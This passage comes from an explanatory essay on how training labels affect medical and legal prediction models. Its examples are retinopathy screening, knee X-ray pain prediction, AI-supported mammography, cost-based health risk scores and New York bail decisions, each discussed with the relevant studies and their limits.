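Something like this seems to have happened when Krause and colleagues tried sharper images. At the resolution of Google's earlier system, 299 by 299 pixels, a microaneurysm could take up a single pixel or less. At 779 by 779, it covered about seven. The researchers measured how often the network gave an eye with at least mild disease a higher score than a healthy eye. Sharper images raised this rate from 95.2% to 98.4% when measured against the adjudicated grades, but by less than one percentage point when measured against the majority grades. The sharper network was probably finding small lesions that the majority had missed, and these counted as false alarms under the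 majority grades.

Adjudication takes a lot of specialists' time, so Krause and colleagues used it for only 3,737 photographs, 0.22% of the total. They trained the network on about 1.7 million others with ordinary grades, and used the adjudicated ones to choose the image resolution, the network's design and the cut-off scores for each grade. Epping and colleagues had similarly used a small number of better answers to correct their crowd's cancer ratings.

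With cut-offs chosen to miss as few cases as possible, the network caught 97.1% of referable cases, compared with 88.1% for the specialists' vote. It also raised 123 false alarms among the 1,603 eyes without referable disease, compared with 10 for the vote. Across the full five-step scale, it agreed with the adjudicated grades about as well as a single doctor did. Krause and colleagues changed the data, resolution and design together, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement over the earlier system came from adjudication. They didn't train the network directly on adjudicated grades, but left that for later work.

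### Results from clinics

In April 2018, US regulators approved IDx-DR, the first system that reads these photographs without a doctor. In trials with 900 patients, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly cleared) was 90.7%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

Google's system has since screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 of these patients from 45 sites. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph and discussed their disagreements. For severe or proliferative disease, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. It understaged four patients, but it graded all four as having moderate disease,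 so they still got a referral.

The team, which included Google employees, left out images on which the ophthalmologists could not agree, and these were probably among the hardest. The sensitivity and specificity also cover only photographs that were clear enough to grade. The system rejected 20.9% of all photographs as too poor to grade, and 32.5% of those from patients over 60, while the ophthalmologists rejected 13.1% overall. The programme also refers patients whose photographs are rejected to a specialist, which is safe, but the model saves no work in those cases.

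A system can also grade photographs that it should reject. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports a test of one system on 343 people at a public health centre in Moga, India. Human graders considered 50 of the 686 eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts. The system rejected only 8% of those 50. It detected 78.9% of referable disease but only 26.5% of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that also threatens sight.

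The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) tested four commercial systems on the same 689 patients in Tanzania. Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.9% to 93.7%, and specificity from 70.3% to 79.0%. Poor photographs lowered sensitivity, which rose to between 91.2% and 96.6% when the researchers excluded images that human graders called ungradable. Three systems found all 93 cases of proliferative disease, and the fourth missed one.

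These four may be better than the typical product, because the researchers identified 26 systems and several developers declined to take part or did not reply. Many published accuracy figures leave out the difficult photographs. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review of screening studies, cites a count of nearly 31 studies that excluded ungradable images from their results.

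### When the alternative is no examination

According to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, about 589 million people had diabetes in 2024, and the world has around 233,000 ophthalmologists, or about one for every 2,500 people with diabetes. Most ophthalmologists practise in rich countries, while about 80% of people with diabetes live in low- and middle-income countries.

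The share of patients with referable disease who reach a specialist through screening is roughly

c × s × a,

where c is the share of them whom the programme examines, s is its sensitivity, and a is the share of those it refers who then attend. Suppose that three specialists vote on every photograph, with a sensitivity of 88.1%, but have time for only one patient in five. They find about 18% of the cases. The least sensitive of the four systems in the Tanzanian comparison would find 84% if it examined everybody. It is less accurate than the specialists' vote, but far more people would keep their sight if they then got treatment.

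A model can also increase attendance at specialist clinics. In a randomised trial with 2,378 people in Tanzania, half received an AI system's result on the spot, followed by counselling from a health worker. According to the trial's protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, the others had the usual service, in which the result came by phone, typically two to four weeks later. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports that, among people with referable disease, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the others. Those who attended came after an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the other group.

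Better grading alone could not have produced a gain this large, because raising sensitivity from 88.1% to 100% increases the number of cases found by only about 14%, while attendance in the trial nearly doubled. Attendance rose because the result was quick and cheap enough to give while the patient was still in the room. A doctor grading photographs at the clinic might have achieved the same increase, but clinics there do not have the staff. Even with the increase, almost two thirds of patients who needed a specialist did not see one within eight weeks, and the published results cover attendance but not sight.

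A smaller trial in Rwanda comes closer to isolating the effect of speed. Researchers randomly assigned 275 patients flagged by an AI system to hear the result either immediately or after a person had graded the images. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that 51.5% of the first group followed the referral, compared with 39.6% of the second (p = 0.048). The difference is only just statistically significant, but it is in the same direction as the Tanzanian result.

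Automation mostly saves money where people already grade every photograph. The review of follow-up appointments cites an estimate from Singapore's national programme that combining models with human graders could save $15 per patient.

False alarms matter more where specialists are scarce, because each one takes an appointment from somebody who may need it. Of the 310 people in the Tanzanian comparison without referable disease, the four systems would have referred between 65 and 92. Krause and colleagues suggested having a person check only the photographs that the model flags. In their own test, that person would have checked 327 images instead of 1,813. But unless the grader is at the clinic, patients with flagged photographs would again have to go home and wait for a phone call.

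## Medical algorithms trained on outcomes instead of doctors' opinions

When retina specialists discussed their disagreements, they corrected mistakes that remained after voting, but the grade they agreed on was still an opinion about a photograph. Some medical images come with a label that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of them, such as a patient's report of how much a knee hurts or a pathologist's findings from the tissue of a suspicious lump. A network trained on such labels may detect something that every doctor who read the images missed.

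### Knee X-rays and the standard grade

Osteoarthritis, a disease that wears away the cartilage in a joint, affects the knees of 10% of men and 13% of women over 60 in the United States. Radiologists usually rate its severity on an X-ray with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe). According to *Review of CNN-Based Approaches for Preprocessing, Segmentation and Classification of Knee Osteoarthritis*, a higher grade means a narrower gap between the bones, larger bony spurs, hardened bone and, at grade 4, deformed bone ends.

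The review *Omega-3 Supplementation and Its Effects on Osteoarthritis* traces the grade to 1957, when Kellgren and Lawrence studied rheumatism in coal miners in north-west England. Of the eight joints they examined, the knee had the highest agreement between readers, with a correlation of .83. This agreement shows there is little noise, but if the scale leaves out something that makes a knee hurt, every radiologist who applies it correctly will leave it out too.

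Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside the knee that the grade does not measure. The cause affects treatment, because physiotherapy and surgery only address problems inside the knee.

In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues investigated this by training a network to predict the pain patients reported. They used a study of 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Over four years, the participants had up to five rounds of X-rays and answered questions about pain during activities such as straightening the knee. Researchers used the answers to score each knee from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. Pierson's team trained the network on 2,877 of the patients and tested it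 on the other 1,295.

The network also learned from radiologists. For each knee, the training procedure tried to minimise

(Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)².

Y is the pain score the patient reported, and Ŷ is the network's prediction of it. The Cⱼ are 19 features that radiologists recorded, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, and the Ĉⱼ are the network's predictions of those. λ sets how much weight the radiologists' features get. Learning to predict these features guides the network towards medically meaningful parts of the image, but the team chose between versions of the network only by how well they predicted pain. The network needs only the X-ray to score a new knee.

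The table shows the gaps in average pain between groups of patients in the test, before and after adjusting for severity. Each percentage is the share of the gap that the adjustment accounts for.

| Gap in pain score between | No adjustment | Adjusted for the radiologists' grade | Adjusted for the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9.7 (9%) | 6.1 (43%) |
| Lower and higher incomes | 4.2 | 3.5 (16%) | 2.9 (32%) |
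| Patients without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8%) | 3.7 (30%) |

Radiologists' grades account for 3% to 16% of the racial gap in pain, and the network accounts for 33% to 56% (95% confidence intervals). X-rays therefore contain information about Black patients' pain that radiologists' grades leave out.

### How much of the gain came from the label

Pierson's team also trained a network of the same design to predict the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. Its predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in the grades and had a smaller error than those of two earlier networks built to do the same. The team used this network only to check that their training procedure worked, and did not test how much of the pain gap it explained. It would presumably have left most of the gap unexplained, as the grade itself did, because it copied the grade so closely.

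When the researchers sorted the pain-trained network's scores into five groups of the same sizes as the radiologists' five grades, the groups matched the grades for only 49% of knees. These coarser scores still accounted for 4.5 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grades did, so the improvement did not come from using a finer scale. It also did not come from weighting the known features better. Although the radiologists' 19 features explained 73% of the variation in the network's scores, adjusting for them left the relationship between the scores and pain unchanged.

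The choice of training patients mattered as well as the label. About 17% of them were Black. When the team removed all the Black patients and retrained the network, it accounted for roughly 21% of the racial gap, 2.3 times the grade's 9%. Networks trained on equally large sets that still included Black patients averaged roughly 44%, or 4.9 times the grade's share. Changing the label therefore helped even without Black patients in the training data, but about two thirds of the improvement over the grade depended on including them.

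### Reported pain is an imperfect measure

*Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis and Knee Pain* found that the Kellgren–Lawrence grade was strongly associated with pain in five racial and ethnic populations, so the grade is useful. But the paper also calls pain subjective, and lists genes, past experience, expectations, mood and culture among the things that affect how people respond to it. A patient's bad mood on the day of the questionnaire probably does little harm to the network, because it doesn't show on an X-ray and so acts as noise in the labels, like the randomly changed digits in Google's experiment.

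A more serious problem would arise if something outside the knee, such as body weight, affected pain and was also detectable in the image. Pierson's team therefore checked whether the network's scores still predicted pain after adjusting for other facts about the patient. Without adjustment, a one-point difference in the predicted score went with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain. This fell to 0.83 after adjusting for race, income and education, and to 0.77 after a separate adjustment for weight, age, sex, past injuries, smoking, clinic and several other factors. Worse network scores also predicted severe pain at later visits among patients who had reported the same level of pain at the start.

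The evidence does not fully support the statement by Jure Leskovec, one of the team, that "the pain is in the knee" (Stanford HAI, *A Better Measuring Stick*, 2021). Grote and Keeling point out in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) that the researchers gave no causal explanation of how the pain arises there, and the team could not say which features of the X-ray the network was using. More than half of the racial gap remained after the adjustment. The network's scores explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade, so neither predicts well how badly a particular patient's knee hurts.

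The scores could still change who gets an operation, because patients with higher grades are more likely to receive an artificial knee. Pierson's team simulated a rule that offered surgery to patients with severe pain and severe damage, judging damage first by the grade and then by the network's score, while keeping the total number of knees rated severe the same. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% with the grade to 22% with the score. Nobody has tested whether the newly eligible patients would benefit from surgery as much as those who qualify now.

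### Breast screening in Sweden

A randomised trial in Sweden tested Transpara, a commercial AI system for breast screening that was trained on later cancer diagnoses. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In the trial, 105,934 women had either this standard double reading or a reading supported by Transpara.

According to the manufacturer's description, reproduced in Innolitics' *Transpara 1.7.0*, the version used in the trial was trained on "biopsy-proven examples of breast cancer, benign abnormalities, and examples of normal tissue". Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) report in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* that the training data comprised more than 200,000 mammograms, over 10,000 of them with biopsy-proven cancers. The data also included earlier false negatives, which are mammograms that radiologists passed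 as clear although the woman had cancer. Labelling these images with the later diagnosis trains the system to flag cancers that a model trained on the radiologists' decisions would learn to miss.

Doctors' opinions still influence these labels. A pathologist decides what the tissue shows, though with much better information than a mammogram provides. Women also have a biopsy only if somebody suspects cancer, which is a form of the selective labels problem. The detailed training data are secret, so outsiders don't know how the manufacturer confirmed that the normal examples were normal. The manufacturer told the FDA (2024), the American regulator, that most normal cases in the test data for a later version had at least a year of normal follow-up.

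*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Swedish clinics used the system. It gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of women expected at each score. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists were supposed to display only after looking at the unmarked images. Radiologists made every recall decision, but they were instructed to recall women in the riskiest 1% for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

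*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) also counted interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result, within two years or before the next round.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
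| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

The rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit of AI support. The trial calculated sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, which brings the totals to about 420 cancers with AI support and 355 without it. Random assignment should have produced groups with roughly equal numbers of cancers. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest must be cancers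 that would otherwise have appeared after the follow-up ended, or would never have caused trouble. Finding harmless cancers raises the measured sensitivity but exposes women to needless treatment.

Interval cancers are a better guide to whether screening caught dangerous tumours in time. They were 12% less common with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening finds more cancers and is unlikely to be much worse at preventing interval cancers, but not yet that it prevents more of them. The extra cancers it found give some reason for optimism. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding tissue, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. About half of the 23 non-invasive cancers were of the highest grade.

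### Separating better detection from less work

The Swedish clinics removed the second radiologist for most women, which saved work, and at the same time gave the remaining readers risk scores and marks. The extra cancers presumably came from the scores and marks, since removing a reader cannot by itself reveal a cancer. The trial had no group in which two radiologists read everything with AI support, so it could not measure how many more cancers that would have found.

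In Germany, Lehnen and colleagues had the same algorithm read 15,356 women's mammograms independently, alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. A mammogram went to a consensus meeting if either radiologist found it suspicious or the algorithm scored it 10.

| | Cancers found | Cases for the consensus meeting | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 | 689 |
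| Two radiologists and the AI system | 115 | 2,264 | 838 |
| One radiologist and the AI system (calculated) | 111 | 1,848 | 704 |

Adding the system to both radiologists found ten more cancers but gave the meeting 61% more cases to discuss. Replacing one radiologist with the system would have saved one reading per woman but given the meeting 32% more cases. It would also have found six more cancers, too few to show that one radiologist with the system is more accurate than two radiologists. A screening programme can therefore use the same software mainly to find more cancers or mainly to save radiologists' time, and should say which it intends.

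The ten cancers that only the system flagged are evidence that it had learned something other than the radiologists' habits, since both readers had judged those images normal. Four of the ten were purely lobular cancers. The system found 13 of the 14 cancers of this type in the study, while the average radiologist found seven. But the system gave 13 cancers a score below 10, including four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. It found eight of the 12 triple-negative cancers and the average radiologist found ten, a difference that could easily be chance. All nine invasive cancers that only the system found were of a less aggressive type. These comparisons leave out any cancer that everyone missed, because the study did not count interval cancers.

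Lehnen and colleagues conclude that human readers remain essential. In its FDA filing, the manufacturer likewise describes Transpara as an addition to a physician's own review of the mammogram, never a replacement for it. Neither study tested screening without radiologists. They also didn't compare Transpara with a similar system trained on radiologists' opinions, so they support training on diagnoses less directly than the knee study supports training on pain.

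### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

An outcome label avoids the experts' shared errors but can contain other errors. American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs, and many choose these patients with software that predicts who will need the most care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used example, an outcome model that predicted how much each patient's health care would cost.

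Costs are a convenient measure of illness, because sicker people usually need more treatment and insurers already record what it costs, but they understate illness in people who have trouble getting treatment. In the United States, health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The model learned this difference and gave Black patients lower scores. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that among patients rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with similar scores.

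A 21% gap in spending would be enough to produce this. Suppose cost is proportional to illness, and the health system spends 79 cents on a Black patient for every $1 it spends on an equally ill white patient. A model that predicted cost perfectly would then give the two patients the same score only if the Black patient were 1/0.79 = 1.27 times as ill. This would happen even if the model had no information about race. More years of spending data would not correct the error, because the underspending is in every year.

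Testing the predictions against actual costs would not reveal the problem either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the cost predictions were equally accurate for Black and white patients. Counting the patients selected could also mislead, because it ignores how ill they were. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample (6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, according to *Augmentation or erosion*) and 17.7% of those who qualified for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the latter share to 46.5%.

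That figure was calculated rather than observed in a hospital that changed its programme. The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, they then worked together on a label that combined predicted costs with the number of active chronic conditions. On one measure, the new label reduced the bias by more than four fifths, and the rest of the system could stay the same.

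The original study covered one algorithm at one academic hospital, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so its figures may not apply elsewhere. But the manufacturer's national data make it unlikely that the problem was limited to that hospital. *Augmentation or erosion* repeats an industry estimate that such tools cover about 200 million Americans a year, but nobody has published a count of how many of the tools still predict costs alone.

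Later researchers have used the case to look for warning signs. The method in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compares candidate labels before anyone builds the full system. Its developers tested three labels (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) on 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs matters when the label is flawed. For example, including frequent specialist visits as an input may improve a prediction of cost but make the score a worse guide to need, because those visits partly reflect who can get an appointment.

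### Who chooses the label

Cost was the wrong label for a programme meant to help the sickest patients, though it would have been right for an insurer forecasting next year's spending. *Introducing the Team Card* traces the bias to an earlier choice between reducing costs and widening access to care. Developers can make that choice without noticing, by using the most complete column of data. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional check would have approved cost as reliable and well measured, and that an ethical review starting after training may come too late to catch the problem.

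The labels in the other two cases also involve a choice. Reported pain is a reasonable label for finding patients who need relief. For deciding who should have surgery, a better label would be how much the operation reduced each patient's pain, but patients who never had the operation have no such label. A biopsy label is the same for a slow-growing cancer and a fast-growing one, although missing the fast-growing one is far more dangerous. Training on deaths from breast cancer would reflect that difference, but collecting enough data would take many years, and treatment would have prevented many of the deaths the model needed to learn from.

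Whoever chooses the label should be able to say what the system is for, why the label measures that, and for which patients the label is likely to be wrong. In the health-cost case, a buyer could have asked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues answered that question with a single hospital's records.

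## Bail judges compared with two kinds of model

Selective labels are a particular problem in court because when a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody can learn whether the defendant would have caused trouble if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using records from New York City. Like Goldberg and Dawes, they trained an outcome model and a model of judgement on the same cases, but they had several hundred thousand defendants instead of a few hundred patients or students.

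### What the judges had to predict

Soon after an arrest in New York, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under state law at the time, the decision was supposed to depend on the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. Most other states also let judges consider whether the defendant might commit a crime.

The records cover arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) reused them in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* and counted 1,460,462 cases, 758,027 of which involved a release decision. Judges released about 74% of the defendants, and roughly 15% of those released missed a court date.

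Kleinberg and colleagues trained their outcome model to predict failure to appear from the current charges, the defendant's criminal record, earlier missed court dates and age, but not race. The model consists of many small decision trees, each fitted to the remaining errors of the trees before it. The study uses "crime" as shorthand for failure to appear, so its best-known result, a large fall in crime, is mostly a fall in missed court dates.

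Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. These figures don't depend on guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved. Unless the judges had other reasons for releasing these people, they missed a risk that could be predicted from the file.

### Selective labels

Finding out whether the model would make better decisions overall requires comparing its choice with the judge's for every defendant. The two choices can combine in four ways.

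| Judge's decision | Model's decision | Would the defendant have come to court? |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Known |
| Release | Jail | Known |
| Jail | Jail | Unknown, but the defendant is in jail either way |
| Jail | Release | Unknown, and the comparison depends on it |

The last row is the problem. We can estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved by looking at released defendants with the same charges, record and age, but the estimate can be wrong if the judge jailed someone for a reason that is not in the file. For example, if a defendant told the judge that she planned to leave the state, the model would treat her like other people with her record and underestimate the risk.

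*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes another way to fill in missing labels. Where experts consistently make the same decision about a kind of case, the method assumes that their prediction was right and uses it as the label. This makes sense if the experts agree because the answer is plain, but if they share a misconception, it enters the training data and the outcome model partly predicts the experts' judgement instead of the outcome.

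### Comparing lenient judges with strict ones

Kleinberg and colleagues instead used the fact that some judges release many more people than others. Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is working in that courtroom on that shift, so the assignment is close to random. The method, called contraction, works like this (with invented numbers):

1. Lenient judges release 85 of every 100 defendants, and strict judges release 75. Because the assignment is close to random, the two groups of defendants are alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded.
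2. The researchers take the 85 people whom the lenient judges released. They know whether each of them came to court.
3. The model ranks these 85 by risk, and the researchers count the ten riskiest as jailed. This leaves 75 released, the same number as under the strict judges.
4. They compare the failures to appear in the two groups of 75.

The real judges fell into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. If the model had chosen the additional defendants to jail, the same increase in jailing would have prevented 20.1% of the failures. The model could also have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more defendants. The stricter judges were therefore jailing many low-risk defendants while releasing other defendants who were high-risk.

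The comparison assumes that cases are assigned to judges almost at random. Rambachan and Ludwig checked this by testing whether lenient judges received different kinds of defendants than colleagues in the same courtroom, on the same shift and day of the week, in the same month. The comparison also tests a lenient judge and the model together, since the judge decides first and the model is then used to choose more people to jail. If the lenient judges are unusually good at spotting risks that aren't in the file, part of the credit belongs to them.

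*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge may set money bail, in which case whether the defendant goes to jail depends on whether he can find the money. A defendant who has paid has a financial reason to return to court, so his behaviour does not show what he would have done if released without bail.

Contraction can also test the effect only of jailing more people than lenient judges do, not of releasing people whom even they would jail. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the method heuristic and replaces it with a formal analysis of what can be inferred from differences between judges.

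### The simulated gains

To estimate what would happen if the model made every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues did have to fill in the last row of the table. They assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded characteristics. At the judges' own jailing rate, the model's choices would have reduced failures to appear by 24.7%. With the number of failures held constant, they would have reduced jailing by 41.9%. Applied to 1,000 defendants, the results are roughly these:

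| | Jailed | Released and failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 113 |
| Model, jailing as many people | 264 | 85 |
| Model, allowing as many failures | 153 | 113 |

These are the most quoted figures from the study, but they depend on a stronger assumption than the comparison of lenient and strict judges does. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that if judges see information that is missing from the records, the data can still narrow the answer only to a range. A single figure, such as the 24.7%, requires assuming that the recorded information accounts for who was released and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. The contraction results make a substantial gain believable, but not that exact number.

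The effect on racial disparities depended on how the researchers used the model. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 82.0% of all defendants and 88.9% of those the judges jailed. Jailing the defendants with the highest predicted risk raised their share of those jailed slightly, to 90.1%, even though the model had no information about race. When Kleinberg and colleagues required equal release rates for every racial group, the share dropped to 82.0%, and failures to appear still fell by 23.0%. The city could therefore have removed the disparity in jailing and kept most of the gain, but only if someone had chosen to write that requirement into the rule.

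### A model of the judges themselves

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model on the same kind of recorded information to predict whether a judge would release a defendant. They then simulated a rule that released the defendants with the highest predicted probability of release.

The model trained on the judges' decisions did better than the judges but worse than the outcome model, so imitation achieved only part of the outcome model's gain. In their review, Kaufmann and Wittmann could not rule out an average gain of zero from modelling experts, so an improvement on working judges is notable.

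The first part of the gain, between the judges and the model trained on their decisions, comes from removing noise. Judges see much that the model doesn't, such as how defendants behave and whether their families have come to court. If judges used this information well, they should have done better than the model. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the unrecorded influences on judges' decisions create "noise, not signal". They suggest that these might include the judge's mood or the defendant's appearance. Two of the team, Ludwig and Mullainathan, later noted that different judges treat the same type of defendant differently, and that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day.

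The second part of the difference, between the model of the judges and the outcome model, comes mainly from the label each was trained on, because the two models had much the same information and a very large number of cases to learn from. Judges as a group must have been ranking some kinds of defendant in the wrong order of risk, which is a shared error, or by something other than risk. Considering other things may not be an error, since a judge might knowingly accept a higher risk that a parent of small children will miss a court date.

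A model that imitates judges can still avoid some mistakes that many of them make. Rambachan and Ludwig found that judges who made detectable mistakes underreacted to risk by treating low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. Suppose judges release 80% of low-risk defendants and 70% of high-risk ones. A rule that jails the defendants least likely to be released will start with the high-risk group, even though the judges barely distinguished between the two. The rule turns a small difference in release rates into a strict ranking, as the chess programs did when they always played the most popular move.

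The shared tendency is harmful when it comes to race. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, asked how much of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York would remain if the two groups had the same risk of misconduct. They needed the average risk of each group, including the people in jail, and estimated it from the differences between judges. For example, if 20% of released defendants misbehave under judges who release 70%, 22% under judges who release 80%, and 24% under judges who release 90%, extending the line gives an estimate of about 26% for a judge who released everyone. Repeating this for each race gives the averages without assuming anything about individual jailed defendants, though the line must continue as the researchers expect.

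They found that about two thirds of the gap came from the release decisions rather than from differences in risk. A model trained on those decisions would reproduce much of this gap. If it had no data on race, it might do so through charges and earlier arrests.

### Whether judges were aiming at something else

The outcome model predicts only whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, but a judge may also care about other consequences. A defendant who would miss a court date might lose his job if jailed, and releasing someone accused of violence might endanger a victim. A judge who weighs these concerns could predict failure to appear perfectly and still look bad in a comparison that counts only missed court dates.

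Kleinberg and colleagues answered part of this objection by showing that their simulated rules also reduced rearrests, including those for violent crimes. If judges had been tolerating more missed court dates in order to prevent violence, they should have done better than the model on violence, but they didn't.

Rambachan (2024) developed a more general test in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. It checks whether any set of priorities, combined with any private information, could explain a judge's decisions if the judge's predictions were accurate. If none could, the judge is making systematic mistakes.

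An invented example shows how the test can detect a mistake despite selective labels. A strict judge sees 100 young defendants with short records. She jails 40 and releases 60, of whom five fail to appear. Lenient colleagues release 90 out of 100 similar defendants, and eight of those fail to appear. Even if all ten of the people they jailed would have failed to appear too, the total would be 18 in 100. Since five of the people the strict judge released failed to appear, at most 13 of the 40 she jailed, or 32.5%, would have done so.

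If she also releases some young defendants with long records, and 45% of them fail to appear, she has jailed people with a risk of at most 32.5% while releasing others with a risk of 45%. Private information about individuals can't justify this, because it should have led her to release the safer people in each group. Leniency towards the young can't either, because everyone in the example is young.

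Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 busiest judges, who had heard 243,118 cases between them, and at least 20% (five judges) failed. This figure is a minimum because the test resolves any doubt about what judges knew in their favour, so a judge who passes may still be making mistakes. For the judges who failed, a statistical rule would have done at least as well over a range of views about how to weigh a missed court date against time in jail.

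The test requires the researchers to specify in advance which recorded facts a judge may care about for their own sake. They tried allowing no such facts, race alone, race with age, and race with whether the charge was a felony. They assumed that all other recorded facts affect the judge's decision only by changing the predicted risk. If judges were deliberately lenient towards married defendants, for example, and marriage also went with a higher or lower risk, the researchers could mistake that leniency for a bad prediction. Without some such restriction no test is possible, because one could explain any decision by supposing that the judge wanted exactly that result.

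### Arrests as a record of policing

Failure to appear is a better label than rearrest in one respect, because the court records whether a defendant turned up, whereas rearrest depends partly on where the police patrol and whom they stop. If two defendants behave the same way but one lives on a heavily policed street, a model that predicts rearrest will learn to give that defendant a higher score. Policing can still affect a model that predicts failure to appear, because its inputs include previous arrests.

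A model trained on the results of biased decisions can end up biased in the opposite direction. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) analyses a model that learns from police searches, where nobody knows whether people who were not searched were carrying anything illegal. Suppose the police search white pedestrians only on strong suspicion and Black pedestrians on weak suspicion. Searches of Black pedestrians will then find something less often, and a model trained on the results will rate Black pedestrians as less likely to be carrying anything. The paper calls this "bias reversal". It happens because the model learns to predict what a search finds, whereas a model that learned to predict whether the police search or arrest someone would inherit the bias.

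Knowing that biased officials produced a bail model's data, or that the model predicts a real event, is not enough to decide whether to reject it. Rearrest depends on police decisions as well as the defendant's conduct, so the simulated fall in rearrests is weaker evidence of less crime than the simulated fall in missed court dates is of better attendance.

### When judges can override the model

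No New York judge used the model that Kleinberg and colleagues built. Courts that use risk scores normally present them as advice, which judges can override. The benefit in practice depends on whether those overrides add relevant information or bring back the noise in judges' own decisions.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first in the country to adopt such a tool. Their study, which NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* summarises, compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at that judge's own release rate. This separates accuracy from leniency, because a judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends will see more misconduct, which does not by itself show poor judgement. To deal with selective labels, they extended the trend across judges, as Arnold and colleagues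 did.

Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges appeared to use relevant private information more, and they reacted less to dramatic events. After such an event, the less accurate judges' release rates fell by as much as 12 percentage points, while the accurate judges' rates stayed near their usual level.

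The average judge's overrides therefore did harm, but a rule against all overrides would have lost the benefit of what the best judges knew. A court could in principle let only those judges override the score. It would need outcome data to identify them, just as Goldberg needed the diagnoses to find his best psychologist. It would also have to explain to the other nine in ten judges why they had lost their discretion.

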